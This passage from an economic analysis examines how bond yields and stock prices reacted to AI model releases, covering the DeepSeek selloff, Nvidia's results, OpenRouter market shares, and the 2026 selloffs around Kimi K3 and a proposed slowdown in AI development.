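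The result did not depend on any single release. This matters because OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into safe bonds. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates made the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fell. The falls in longer-maturity yields around the 17 releases also remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

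Releases have become so frequent that their windows overlap, which is a harder problem. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025. Each window covers 31 trading days, with 15 on either side of the release, so those sixteen windows add up to almost 500 days in a year with about 250 trading days, and the average day fell in about two of them. The regression separates the releases' effects by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

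### How the result changed

The first version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025), covered 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 and included DeepSeek among the developers. Yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points, and Andrews and Farboodi suggested in the abstract that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects. By September 2025, they reported the median fall instead, over 10 basis points for most maturities, but their interpretation was much the same.

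The 2026 version doubles the number of dates, moves DeepSeek to a supplementary check and adds the Metaculus split to the main results. The fall in yields still appears, which is reassuring because about half the data is new. But Andrews and Farboodi now say that their data cannot show what the fall means. Their estimates of how much investors' beliefs changed have also varied between versions. If the fall came only from investors becoming less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of limitless abundance, the average release would have lowered the yearly chance they assign to such an outcome by 0.132 percentage points in the first version, 0.208 in the second and 0.098 in the third.

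### Closed models and open-weight models

Nearly all the models in the 2025 studies were closed, meaning their developers kept the weights private. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added many open-weight models, including those from Meta, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. In the 15 trading days either side of a release, long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed model and rose by about 10 around the median open one. The average effect across all 47 releases was close to zero.

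Björkegren estimated that the 2025 results implied two years of AI releases had left long-term yields about 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, a puzzlingly large effect when yields averaged about 4.25%. If open models push yields up, the total effect could be much smaller.

The rise in yields around open models held up less well across methods than the fall around closed models or the gap between the two groups. In Björkegren's main regression, 30-year yields rose by 11 to 15 basis points around open models, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08. With other methods, the median rise was mostly within the range that random dates produced, and the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend in some tests that controlled for other news.

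The two studies also differ on whether the change in yields after a release depends on how Metaculus forecasts moved. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases after which forecasts moved earlier and those after which they moved later. Mixing open and closed models could hide such a difference if they affect yields in opposite directions, but Björkegren's separate estimates for each group were too imprecise to tell. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their own sample and still found that yields fell mainly when forecasts moved earlier, though with less statistical significance.

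DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are both in Björkegren's open group, and the average rise in yields around open models fits the view that investors expected cheap, widely available AI to help the rest of the economy. But an average over 23 releases doesn't show what happened around those two. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, so the 15 trading days after V3 are almost the same days as the 15 before R1. Any change in yields during those weeks could be due to either model or to neither. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, so there is no sign that bond investors treated DeepSeek differently from other open models.

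### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

The simplest explanation, based on the interest-rate formula, is that if uncertainty hasn't changed, yields fall because investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, which would eliminate most of the usual growth in US consumption per person. Investors are unlikely to have become this pessimistic while forecasters thought AI was arriving sooner.

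A lower chance of extinction or abundance cannot fully explain the changes in bond prices either. Either outcome would make an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS bond of the same maturity both worthless. If investors had only come to think those outcomes less likely, the two prices would have risen by the same percentage and their ratio would not have changed. But the ratio did change for maturities of nine years or more, although the statistical evidence was marginal at the shorter end of that range.

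Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, but it should lower long-term yields more because the uncertainty compounds over time. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of this pattern.

The economist Caleb Maresca argues that the people who buy safe bonds may not be the ones who profit from AI. Workers who fear for their wages will save more, even if the economy is about to grow quickly. In Maresca's model (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, and the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In Caballero's version, safe rates could fall even if everyone expected to be better off, because AI raises the wealth of rich households, who save more of each extra dollar than other people and so bid up the price of safe assets.

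These models are sensitive to their assumptions. A year earlier, Maresca (2025) predicted in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that one-year interest rates would rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In that model, whoever owns more capital when AI arrives gets more of the income from automated work. Bonds don't give their owners that advantage, so they must pay much more to attract buyers.

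**Safer government debt.** Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, drop the assumption that Treasuries are free of risk. Future budget surpluses back the debt, and faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. Using official US budget projections, they put the loss of revenue from 0.1 percentage points less productivity growth over a decade at $572 billion, while mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Growth that was 0.1 points faster would add about $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, or 4%, even after allowing for the higher real interest rates that growth brings. If investors fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 70 basis points. (A note at the end of the essay uses 101 for the same case.)

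On these figures, investors would have had to raise their growth expectations only slightly. Lustig and colleagues report that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 of the earlier releases. At 70 basis points for each 0.1 points of growth, that amounts to about 0.013 points of extra growth per release, or 0.2 points in total, which is far easier to believe than a cut of 1.47 points. This explanation depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, though, and Lustig and colleagues note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

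If US debt had become safer, it should also have become cheaper to insure. Andrews and Farboodi looked at five-year credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the US government defaults, and found no clear change in their price. This counts against the fiscal explanation but doesn't refute it, because a government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce the real value of its debts without missing a payment. Lustig and colleagues expect lower inflation to account for part of the fall in yields. In the 2026 data, however, expected inflation fell more consistently around the disappointing releases than around the impressive ones.

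The table shows a prediction that helps to separate each explanation from the others.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Slower expected growth | Economists and investors cut their growth forecasts after releases | No direct test, but AI forecasts moved earlier |
| Extreme outcomes less likely | The ratio of Treasury to TIPS prices stays the same | It changed at longer maturities |
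| Workers save because they fear losing out | Investors require a much higher extra return on shares | Not measured around releases |
| Wealthy households save their gains | Share prices rise as yields fall | No clear rise in the S&P 500 or Nvidia |
| US government debt becomes safer | Insuring the debt gets cheaper, and Treasury yields fall relative to company bond yields | Neither happened clearly |

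Each of these explanations has weaknesses, and more than one could be true. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, a large bond manager, cites both extra saving and a better fiscal outlook to argue that AI could lower interest rates for some years even if it eventually raises growth. Repeating the study with the bonds of a country that has little debt, such as Switzerland, would help test the fiscal explanation. If yields there fell as much as in the United States, that explanation would be less plausible.

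### Borrowing to build data centres

AI also affects yields because companies borrow to pay for it. When they sell large amounts of long-term bonds, they compete with the government for the same investors and push yields up. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets that year. Analysts blamed this borrowing, along with inflation and changing expectations of the US central bank, for a fall in bond prices in May that took 30-year Treasury yields to their highest level since 2007. One fund manager quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026) compared the spending on AI to a federal stimulus package.

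*How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) also identifies less obvious routes, such as companies borrowing at a floating rate and then using swaps to fix it. Yields can rise because hyperscalers are borrowing heavily, even if the lenders expect nothing unusual from AI, so high yields in 2026 are not good evidence that investors shared Chow and colleagues' view of the future.

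### Can bond yields measure the returns to scale?

This borrowing is the most direct connection between bond yields and scaling. If investors decided that larger data centres were no longer worth building, they would expect less borrowing and long-term yields should fall. But yields would also fall if DeepSeek's methods let companies build fewer data centres for the same work, so investors' reasons are as hard to infer from yields as from chip shares.

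The studies of model releases address the question even less directly. Investors learn from a release how good a model is, but its quality depends on better algorithms and post-training as well as scale. Even a clear response to more capable models would not show whether investors attributed the improvement to extra computing power, or whether they expected the developers or their customers to keep the gains.

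A researcher could try to isolate the effect of scale by comparing releases. The 30 releases include GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly by scaling up pretraining, and o1-preview, which relied on reasoning. But random movements in yields make such a comparison difficult. If yields typically move 6 basis points in a day, these movements add up to about 33 basis points over a 31-day window. Averaging 30 unrelated releases reduces this noise to about 6 basis points, which is just small enough for an effect of 10 basis points to be visible. With only five releases that depended mainly on larger pretraining runs, the noise would be about 15 basis points, too large for the same effect to be visible.

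## Did later events show that the DeepSeek selloff was a mistake?

Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected chip demand to slump were wrong about demand. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than tripled between October 2024 and October 2026, and its gross margin stayed about the same. The fear that models would become a commodity has held up better, at least on one marketplace where customers can switch easily. But a reasonable bet can lose, so these results don't settle whether selling was a mistake.

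Someone who sold AI shares because of DeepSeek presumably expected at least one of these things to happen:

- Nvidia would sell fewer chips.
- Nvidia would earn less on each chip.
- Hyperscalers would cut their capex.
- American AI developers would lose business to cheaper models.

### Chip sales and margins

Hyperscalers raised their capital spending instead of making the expected cuts, and much of the money went to Nvidia.

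| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| April 2025 | $44 billion | 60.5% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |

Nvidia's low margin in April 2025 had little to do with DeepSeek. The company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for chips that new US export rules stopped it from selling to China. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 71%, and it was back to 75% within about a year. Nvidia reported an operating profit of $21.9 billion for the quarter to October 2024. Two years later, quarterly operating profit was $77.5 billion, having grown slightly faster than revenue.

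Axios wrote in the week of the selloff that it was naive to believe Nvidia could keep gross margins of 90% "more or less indefinitely". Nvidia's overall margin was nearer 75%, and the company has kept it so far. Jeffrey Emanuel argued that competitors would eventually erode Nvidia's profits, and he could still prove right because he gave no date for this.

Aswath Damodaran's valuation after the selloff implied that Nvidia would sell about $180 billion of AI chips in 2035. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was already running at about $430 billion a year. Some of that is networking equipment rather than chips, but far too little to explain the gap. His forecast from before DeepSeek, of $300 billion in the mid-2030s, was also too low.

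Demand also spread beyond the hyperscalers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre products Nvidia sold that quarter. Smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other customers bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia supports part of this demand with income guarantees.

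Two details in Nvidia's latest reports are reasons for caution. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, which has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Adjusted for the extra week, growth is only about 4%, compared with 20% in the quarter before. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to fall to 71–72%. But the forecast excludes data-centre chip sales to China, and one quarter's guidance is too little to show that competition is finally reducing Nvidia's margins.

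Nvidia's accounts are also under scrutiny. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, reported that the company had to delay its full quarterly filing. The delay does not mean the revenue figures are wrong. They would have to be overstated by an enormous amount for the prediction that chip sales would fall to be correct, especially as the hyperscalers separately report spending more.

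### What the share price shows

Nvidia closed at $142.62 on 24 January 2025, the last trading day before the selloff. It had recovered most of its loss by mid-February, according to Fintool. Then President Trump's tariff announcements brought down the market, and in early April Nvidia closed below $95, about a third lower than before the selloff. It returned to its 24 January price only in June. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

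Insurance Journal reported that by the first anniversary of the selloff, the shares had gained 58%. That gain is measured from the price after the 17% fall, so an investor who had owned the shares since the Friday before the selloff was still up about 31%.

By December 2026, Nvidia's shares had fallen back below their price before the DeepSeek selloff. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) reported that on 20 November they were more than 47% below their October peak. It attributed the fall mainly to Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive and investigations into the company, but investors had already been questioning how long AI demand would last. A Chinese financial news report, 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), gave a price of $136.81 on 4 December, which was 4% less than on the Friday before the selloff.

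Even someone who sold at the bottom on 27 January 2025 had by then missed a gain of only about 15%, or roughly 8% a year, though the sale had looked disastrous in January 2026.

The share price is therefore a poor test of what investors believed about chips. In January 2025 the market valued Nvidia at about 45 times its annualized profit (the latest quarter's profit multiplied by four). In December 2026 the multiple was about 13. If investors expected a slump in sales, they were far too pessimistic, but a shareholder who correctly predicted the sales could still have lost money.

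### Did American developers lose business?

Data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, give some evidence on commoditisation. Taboga used the data to estimate how many tokens models processed in a week. The American figures cover only closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | The four US developers | All other models | US developers' share |
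|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 0.19 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 2.88 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 44.81 trillion | 23% |

The four developers' volume grew nearly fortyfold in eighteen months, but their share fell by almost two-thirds. The share barely changed in the year after R1's release. Nearly all of the loss came in the first half of 2026, as cheaper models took over most of this market. Anyone who concluded at the first anniversary of the release that DeepSeek had been a false alarm did so just before this shift.

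DeepSeek was not solely responsible, since by 2026 customers could also choose open-weight models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, among others. OpenAI and Google had also released open-weight models, which Taboga counts among "all other models", so part of the 77% belongs to the same American companies.

OpenRouter's customers also probably care more about price than the average customer does, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter attracted more customers over the period, so its hundredfold growth overstates the growth in AI use generally.

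The four developers' share of tokens also differs from their share of revenue. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from mid-2025 in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still applied in July 2026, and all the other models were open, the four developers would have received about 71% of the spending with 23% of the tokens, compared with about 93% of the spending in January 2025 on the same assumptions. This estimate is rough because prices have changed, but it suggests that their share of spending fell much less than their share of tokens.

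Many customers had reasons to keep paying more. A bank or hospital may need a supplier it can hold legally responsible for data handling, and a software team that has built its tools around one model must rebuild those tools to switch. These obstacles matter less when the savings are large. Taboga reports that Lindy, a startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

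Other evidence suggests that the leading American developers still had valuable businesses. 每日经济新闻 reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. Revenue had not grown for two months and was almost 20% below OpenAI's internal target, but the people who disclosed this mostly blamed a lukewarm response to its latest model. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.18 trillion on 20 November, so they probably did not expect it to end up selling a commodity at cost.

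The fear of commoditisation was partly justified. Cheaper models took a large share of a fast-growing market, but American developers' sales also grew.

This kind of competition doesn't have to hurt chipmakers, because open-weight models also run on chips. In July 2026 Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its Kimi service because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. An investor could have correctly predicted cheap rivals to OpenAI and still been wrong to sell Nvidia shares in response.

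### The case that investors overreacted

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the selloff was a "massive overreaction". Eric Diton, president of the investment firm Wealth Alliance, told Bloomberg that investors had feared Nvidia would be unable to sell its expensive chips, and that this was "just obviously not true". Hassabis had an interest in playing down DeepSeek because his laboratory competes with it, but the sales figures support both men on chip demand.

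Not every fund manager dismissed the episode. Allen Bond of Jensen Investment Management said DeepSeek had shown that companies could use AI effectively without always having the newest and fastest chips. Others told Brusnahan that it would be a "mistake to discount China" (*Managers warn of further AI competition from China*). Events on OpenRouter over the next six months supported that warning.

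The argument that investors overreacted is weaker if it relies only on later events. Fortune (2025) argued the day after the selloff that it is rational to leave an investment when new information could disprove the assumptions behind it. One outcome reveals little about whether the decision to sell was sound, as a small calculation shows.

In the earlier example with two possible futures, a 17% fall meant that investors gave a collapse in chip demand a 34% chance. A critic might say the right figure was 5%. Demand then held up, which was 66% likely on the investors' estimate and 95% likely on the critic's. This outcome favours the critic only slightly. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the critic's about a 59% chance, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.66) ≈ 0.59.

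### Could investors have known?

In January 2025, investors could have foreseen the growth in chip demand, but it was far from certain. Nvidia's response to the selloff, quoted in Fortune (2025), repeated Huang's November argument about inference and reasoning models. The argument proved correct, but investors again heard it from the company that sold the chips.

Even optimistic analysts underestimated Nvidia's growth. Applying the growth rates they forecast in November 2024 to Nvidia's latest quarter at the time gives quarterly revenue of about $63 billion by late 2026, a little over half the actual figure. The fiscal years don't match exactly, but the difference is large.

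Taboga attributes the growth to two changes. Cheaper tokens led people to use more of them, and developers moved towards reasoning models and agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and use more tokens per task. A seller in January 2025 could reasonably have doubted that agents would become useful enough to matter so soon.

Taboga also calls the result the Jevons paradox in practice. Higher sales fit that explanation but don't prove it, because nobody knows how many chips Nvidia would have sold if AI had stayed expensive.

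Suppose the average price of a token fell to a tenth in the year after R1's release. Use on OpenRouter rose about fourteenfold that year. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.15 and cheaper models increased the demand for chips. But if use would have doubled at the old price, the price cut caused only a sevenfold rise and the elasticity was about 0.85. Cheaper models would then have reduced chip demand by about 30% from what it would otherwise have been, even though chip sales grew.

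A researcher could get closer to an answer by studying individual price cuts. If a provider halves the price of a model without changing the model, the increase in use over the next few weeks is much easier to attribute to price. The researcher would also have to measure customers' total spending, because some of them will have moved from another model.

### Evidence of a mistake at the time

A better way to judge the selloff is to ask whether investors misused the information they had. Some may have mistaken the $5.6 million for the full cost of developing DeepSeek's models, an error they could have avoided by reading DeepSeek's own report. News stories and social media posts repeated the error, but no survey shows how many people who sold Nvidia stock believed it.

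Much of the bad news remained even when the cost figure was read correctly, because V3's training run still looked far cheaper than Llama's on a like-for-like basis. An investor who understood the figure could still have concluded that developers would need fewer chips.

The month between the cost figure's publication and the selloff is harder to square with the view that the market judged correctly. Either the figure justified a large part of the 17% drop and Nvidia's shares had been too expensive since December, or it didn't and they became too cheap on 27 January. R1 and the first attempts to reproduce its method were new information, so both prices could have been reasonable, but only if R1 accounts for most of the fall. Nvidia's shares rose in the week R1 came out.

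A fast rebound without new information would be the clearest sign of panic, and Tuesday's partial recovery looks like such a rebound. Investors traded 819 million Nvidia shares on Monday, according to Fintool, up from 235 million the previous Friday. Such heavy trading fits with many owners selling in a hurry, although investors who disagreed with each other about DeepSeek would also have traded a lot.

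The rest of the recovery took longer, and during that time the hyperscalers said they were going ahead with their spending plans. Investors who bought Nvidia back after those announcements may have been correcting a mistake, or they may have been responding to new evidence that its customers would not cut their orders.

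## Were the AI selloffs of 2026 about scaling?

Very little of the news behind the AI selloffs of 2026 suggested that bigger models had stopped improving. Investors sold chip shares in July as a Chinese startup nearly matched the best American models, and in September after AI executives called for a slowdown. They sold again in November, first because American voters had turned against data centres and then amid high interest rates and a crisis at Nvidia. These events gave investors reasons to expect fewer chip orders or lower profits. Only a July report that Google's next model had missed its targets resembled the scaling-wall reports of November 2024.

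### Kimi K3, 15 to 17 July

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It ranked third in the world on an index of tests compiled by Artificial Analysis. Commentators immediately compared it with R1, and Taboga later compared the market's reactions to the two releases.

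| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

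The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount in both selloffs, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025, companies that supply data centres had the largest losses. In July 2026, Nvidia lost much less, several hyperscalers lost more, and Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers listed in Hong Kong, fell the most.

Taboga attributes the difference to what investors learned about cost from each release. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh as much per output token as OpenAI did for o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same tests. Running all the tests on K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.8 times as much as on xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5. K3 was also the slowest of the six models compared.

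K3 therefore gave investors little reason to think that a given capability needed fewer chips. Taboga reads the price moves as a response to a new supplier selling at roughly the market price. That would hurt companies that sell little besides models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares fell slightly or rose.

Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, made a similar point about hardware in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. He said K3 was so large that running it well required Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. Anyone could download the model free but would still have to buy or rent the chips. Investors in Chinese chipmakers may have reasoned the same way. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that shares in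 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. rose as much as 5.4% in Shanghai on 20 July, on expectations that competition among developers would increase spending on infrastructure.

The effect on the leading American developers is less clear. Futures on OpenAI fell 5.0% over Taboga's window and those on Anthropic fell 1.8%. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, said the release had reduced estimates of the two companies' combined value by $314 billion. A 5% fall would amount to that much only if they were worth more than $6 trillion together, so either the estimates came from a different period or the two measures differ widely.

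### How much of the fall did K3 cause?

Taboga presents these returns as descriptive, not as effects of the releases. Other news could have hidden part of an effect or added to it, so the returns are not even upper limits on those effects. That news included company results and the war with Iran, and by July chip shares had already been slumping for weeks.

The timing gives a rough idea of how much this matters. *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* (张, 2026), a Chinese analysis of Zhipu's fall, reports that Moonshot released K3 in the early hours of 17 July in China. It was then the afternoon of 16 July in New York, and trading in Hong Kong had finished hours before. The table splits each two-day return by day. Where only one day's change was published, the other is calculated from the two-day total.

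| | 16 July | 17 July | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.0% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −2.4% | −2.2% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.5% | −2.1% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | −1.8% | −15.6% | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | −9.2% | −28.5% | −35.1% |

About half of Nvidia's loss came on 16 July, when the release was at most a few hours old. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026) described a 4.3% fall in the S&P 500's chip shares that day without mentioning K3. It linked the fall to investors' high expectations, which TSMC's 77% rise in quarterly profit had not met. Chip shares made up just over 20% of the S&P 500, so their fall alone would have lowered the index by almost 0.9%. The index fell only 0.5%, so the other shares rose by about 0.4% on average.

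Most of Alphabet's two-day loss also came on 16 July, but for a reason unrelated to Moonshot. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) blamed the fall on a reported delay to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. The model had missed internal performance targets, according to *US stock indexes finished mostly lower with underperformance in the Nasdaq* (2026). Bloomberg reported much the same about an earlier Gemini model in November 2024, and Alphabet's shares barely reacted.

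The Gemini report is the most plausible case of scaling news in the 2026 selloffs, but it doesn't say why the model fell short. A developer can miss a target because more computing power brought too little improvement, because the training went wrong or because a rival raised the standard. Only the first would be evidence of a scaling wall. Investors had good reason to suspect a problem at Google rather than a scaling wall, since Moonshot was about to release a very large model that came close to the best available.

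The chip slump had also begun well before K3. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the chip index fell 12% in two sessions at the start of July, while the Dow Jones index set a record and investors moved from chips to software. Before trading opened on 17 July, the chip index was almost 18% below its June peak. *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the decline passed 20% that day, the usual definition of a bear market.

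Journalists disagreed about how much K3 added to the selloff. Choe (2026) wrote in *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping* that it "further shook markets". ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) attributed the same day's fall to profit-taking, doubts about AI spending and expected interest-rate rises, and did not mention K3. By Monday chip shares had recovered some of their losses, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street indexes fall, with Iran and earnings season in focus* (2026).

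The case that K3 moved prices is much stronger for the Chinese developers. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model, and 张 notes that Zhipu and Moonshot were both selling models for large programming projects. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on a public ranking of coding ability. Zhipu's shares fell another 19.6% on 20 July, after the period Taboga studied, bringing their loss to almost half their value in three trading days.

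But Zhipu's shares were unusually vulnerable, because their price was so high relative to revenue that a small cut in expected growth could cause a very large loss. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) gives a closing value for 17 July which implies that the company was worth about HK$720 billion ($92 billion) the day before. At the end of March, its platform for selling access to its models was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of only $250 million. Even if an unconfirmed report that this rate had since reached $1 billion was right, investors were paying about 90 times revenue.

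Zhipu also needed investors' money to keep growing. By the end of June it had spent 93% of what it raised in its January listing, and in July it sold new shares at HK$1,588 each to raise another HK$31 billion. On 17 July the shares closed at HK$1,107, leaving the buyers down 30% within days. 张 argues that K3 only triggered the fall, and that investors had stopped believing a technical lead could last more than a few weeks.

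That belief matters for the economic returns to scale. If a model costs $600 million to develop and earns an extra $100 million a month while it leads, the developer needs a six-month lead to recover its money. With a six-week lead, it recovers only a quarter, even if the model is much better than its predecessor. Moonshot faced the same problem because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days, and it overtook K3.

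K3 was a very large model that performed very well, so it provided no evidence against the technical returns to scale. But its size alone doesn't show how much computing power Moonshot used, and nobody outside the company knew which chips it was trained on.

### The rest of July

Some investors were already preparing for slower growth in hyperscaler spending by selling shares in chipmakers and buying shares in their customers, according to *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026). Alexis Bossard of Edmond de Rothschild Asset Management had cut holdings of chip shares and bought more Amazon stock. Alberto Conca of the investment firm LFG+ZEST had sold memory-chip and equipment makers, bought hyperscalers and healthcare companies, and added put options on some chipmakers, which pay out if the shares fall.

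Their reasoning allowed for spending to keep growing. UBS expected hyperscaler capex to rise 76% in 2026, to $673 billion, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028.

| Year | Capex | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $673 billion | $291 billion |
| 2027 | $841 billion | $168 billion |
| 2028 | $892 billion | $50 billion |

On this forecast, chipmakers would sell more every year and still disappoint investors who had paid for rapid growth. Masoni cites a warning from Empirical Research that analysts' revenue forecasts for chipmakers were too high given their customers' expected capex. For those forecasts to be met, hyperscalers would have to raise their spending plans again or chipmakers would have to find other buyers.

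A slowdown of this kind is weak evidence that scaling had stopped producing returns, because two more years of 76% growth would have taken capex above $2 trillion, which the hyperscalers could hardly have financed. Conca's argument was about cash, which he said was "almost completely drained by capex". Lenders were also becoming less eager. In February investors bid for nearly five times as many bonds as the big technology companies were selling, but by July they were bidding for less than twice as many.

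The slowdown was not certain either. Madeleine Ronner of the fund manager DWS said that investors' forecasts for 2027 were well above analysts' published forecasts. By late October, the four largest hyperscalers' plans for 2026 were already 10% above the UBS forecast, though UBS may have counted different companies.

The Nasdaq fell 3.2% over July, its worst July in 20 years, and by 29 July it was 10% below its June peak. Subhani (2026) reported in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* that large investors, including hedge funds that had led the rally, cut their technology holdings at an unprecedented pace in the last week of the month. Chip shares were likely to be sold because 82% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey had called them the most crowded trade, and none said they were betting against them.

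Investors sold the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Micron after ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese rival, listed in Shanghai on 27 July and rose almost 500% on its first day. Subhani considers the selling an overreaction because ChangXin did not yet make the most advanced memory for AI data centres on a commercial scale. In any case, a new supplier of memory threatens the margins of existing ones without reducing demand for AI.

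Investors reacted differently to different companies that were building AI capacity. Amazon and Microsoft rallied on their results, while SpaceX fell after spending more than $18 billion in a quarter, mostly on computing for its loss-making AI unit. Microsoft also said it would assume its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. To earn 10% a year on $100 billion of buildings, an owner needs about $13.1 billion of cash a year over 15 years but only $11.0 billion over 25. The longer life helps if the buildings do last that long, but changing the accounting assumption brings in no extra cash.

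By 11 August technology shares had recovered from July's losses, though many analysts doubted that the rebound would last.

### The slowdown trade of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger safety measures and slower development of new models. Demonstrations of what models could do in cyberattacks had alarmed people in the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders quickly supported Amodei. Under some proposals, governments would have imposed the slowdown.

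When markets opened on Monday, investors sold chipmakers and bought most of the hyperscalers. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the following changes for that morning.

| Company or index | Change on the morning of 14 September |
|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | Almost −6% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | −5% to −6% |
| Nvidia | More than −3% |
| Amazon | −1.6% |
| Meta | +1.4% |
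| Microsoft | +1.6% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, hyperscalers would "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their capital spending fell, leaving them with much more cash. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and used the ones it had.

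The share price may have risen because investors thought the last dollars of capex were earning less than they cost. Cancelling a planned data centre that would have lost money should raise the share price. But the rise has several other possible explanations.

All the companies would have slowed down together. In the earlier example of two cloud companies, each gained by building, but both would have earned more if neither had built. News that both must stop would raise both share prices, even though each company's investment had been profitable. The September gains could mean that spending was unprofitable for the industry as a whole, even if no company had made a mistake.

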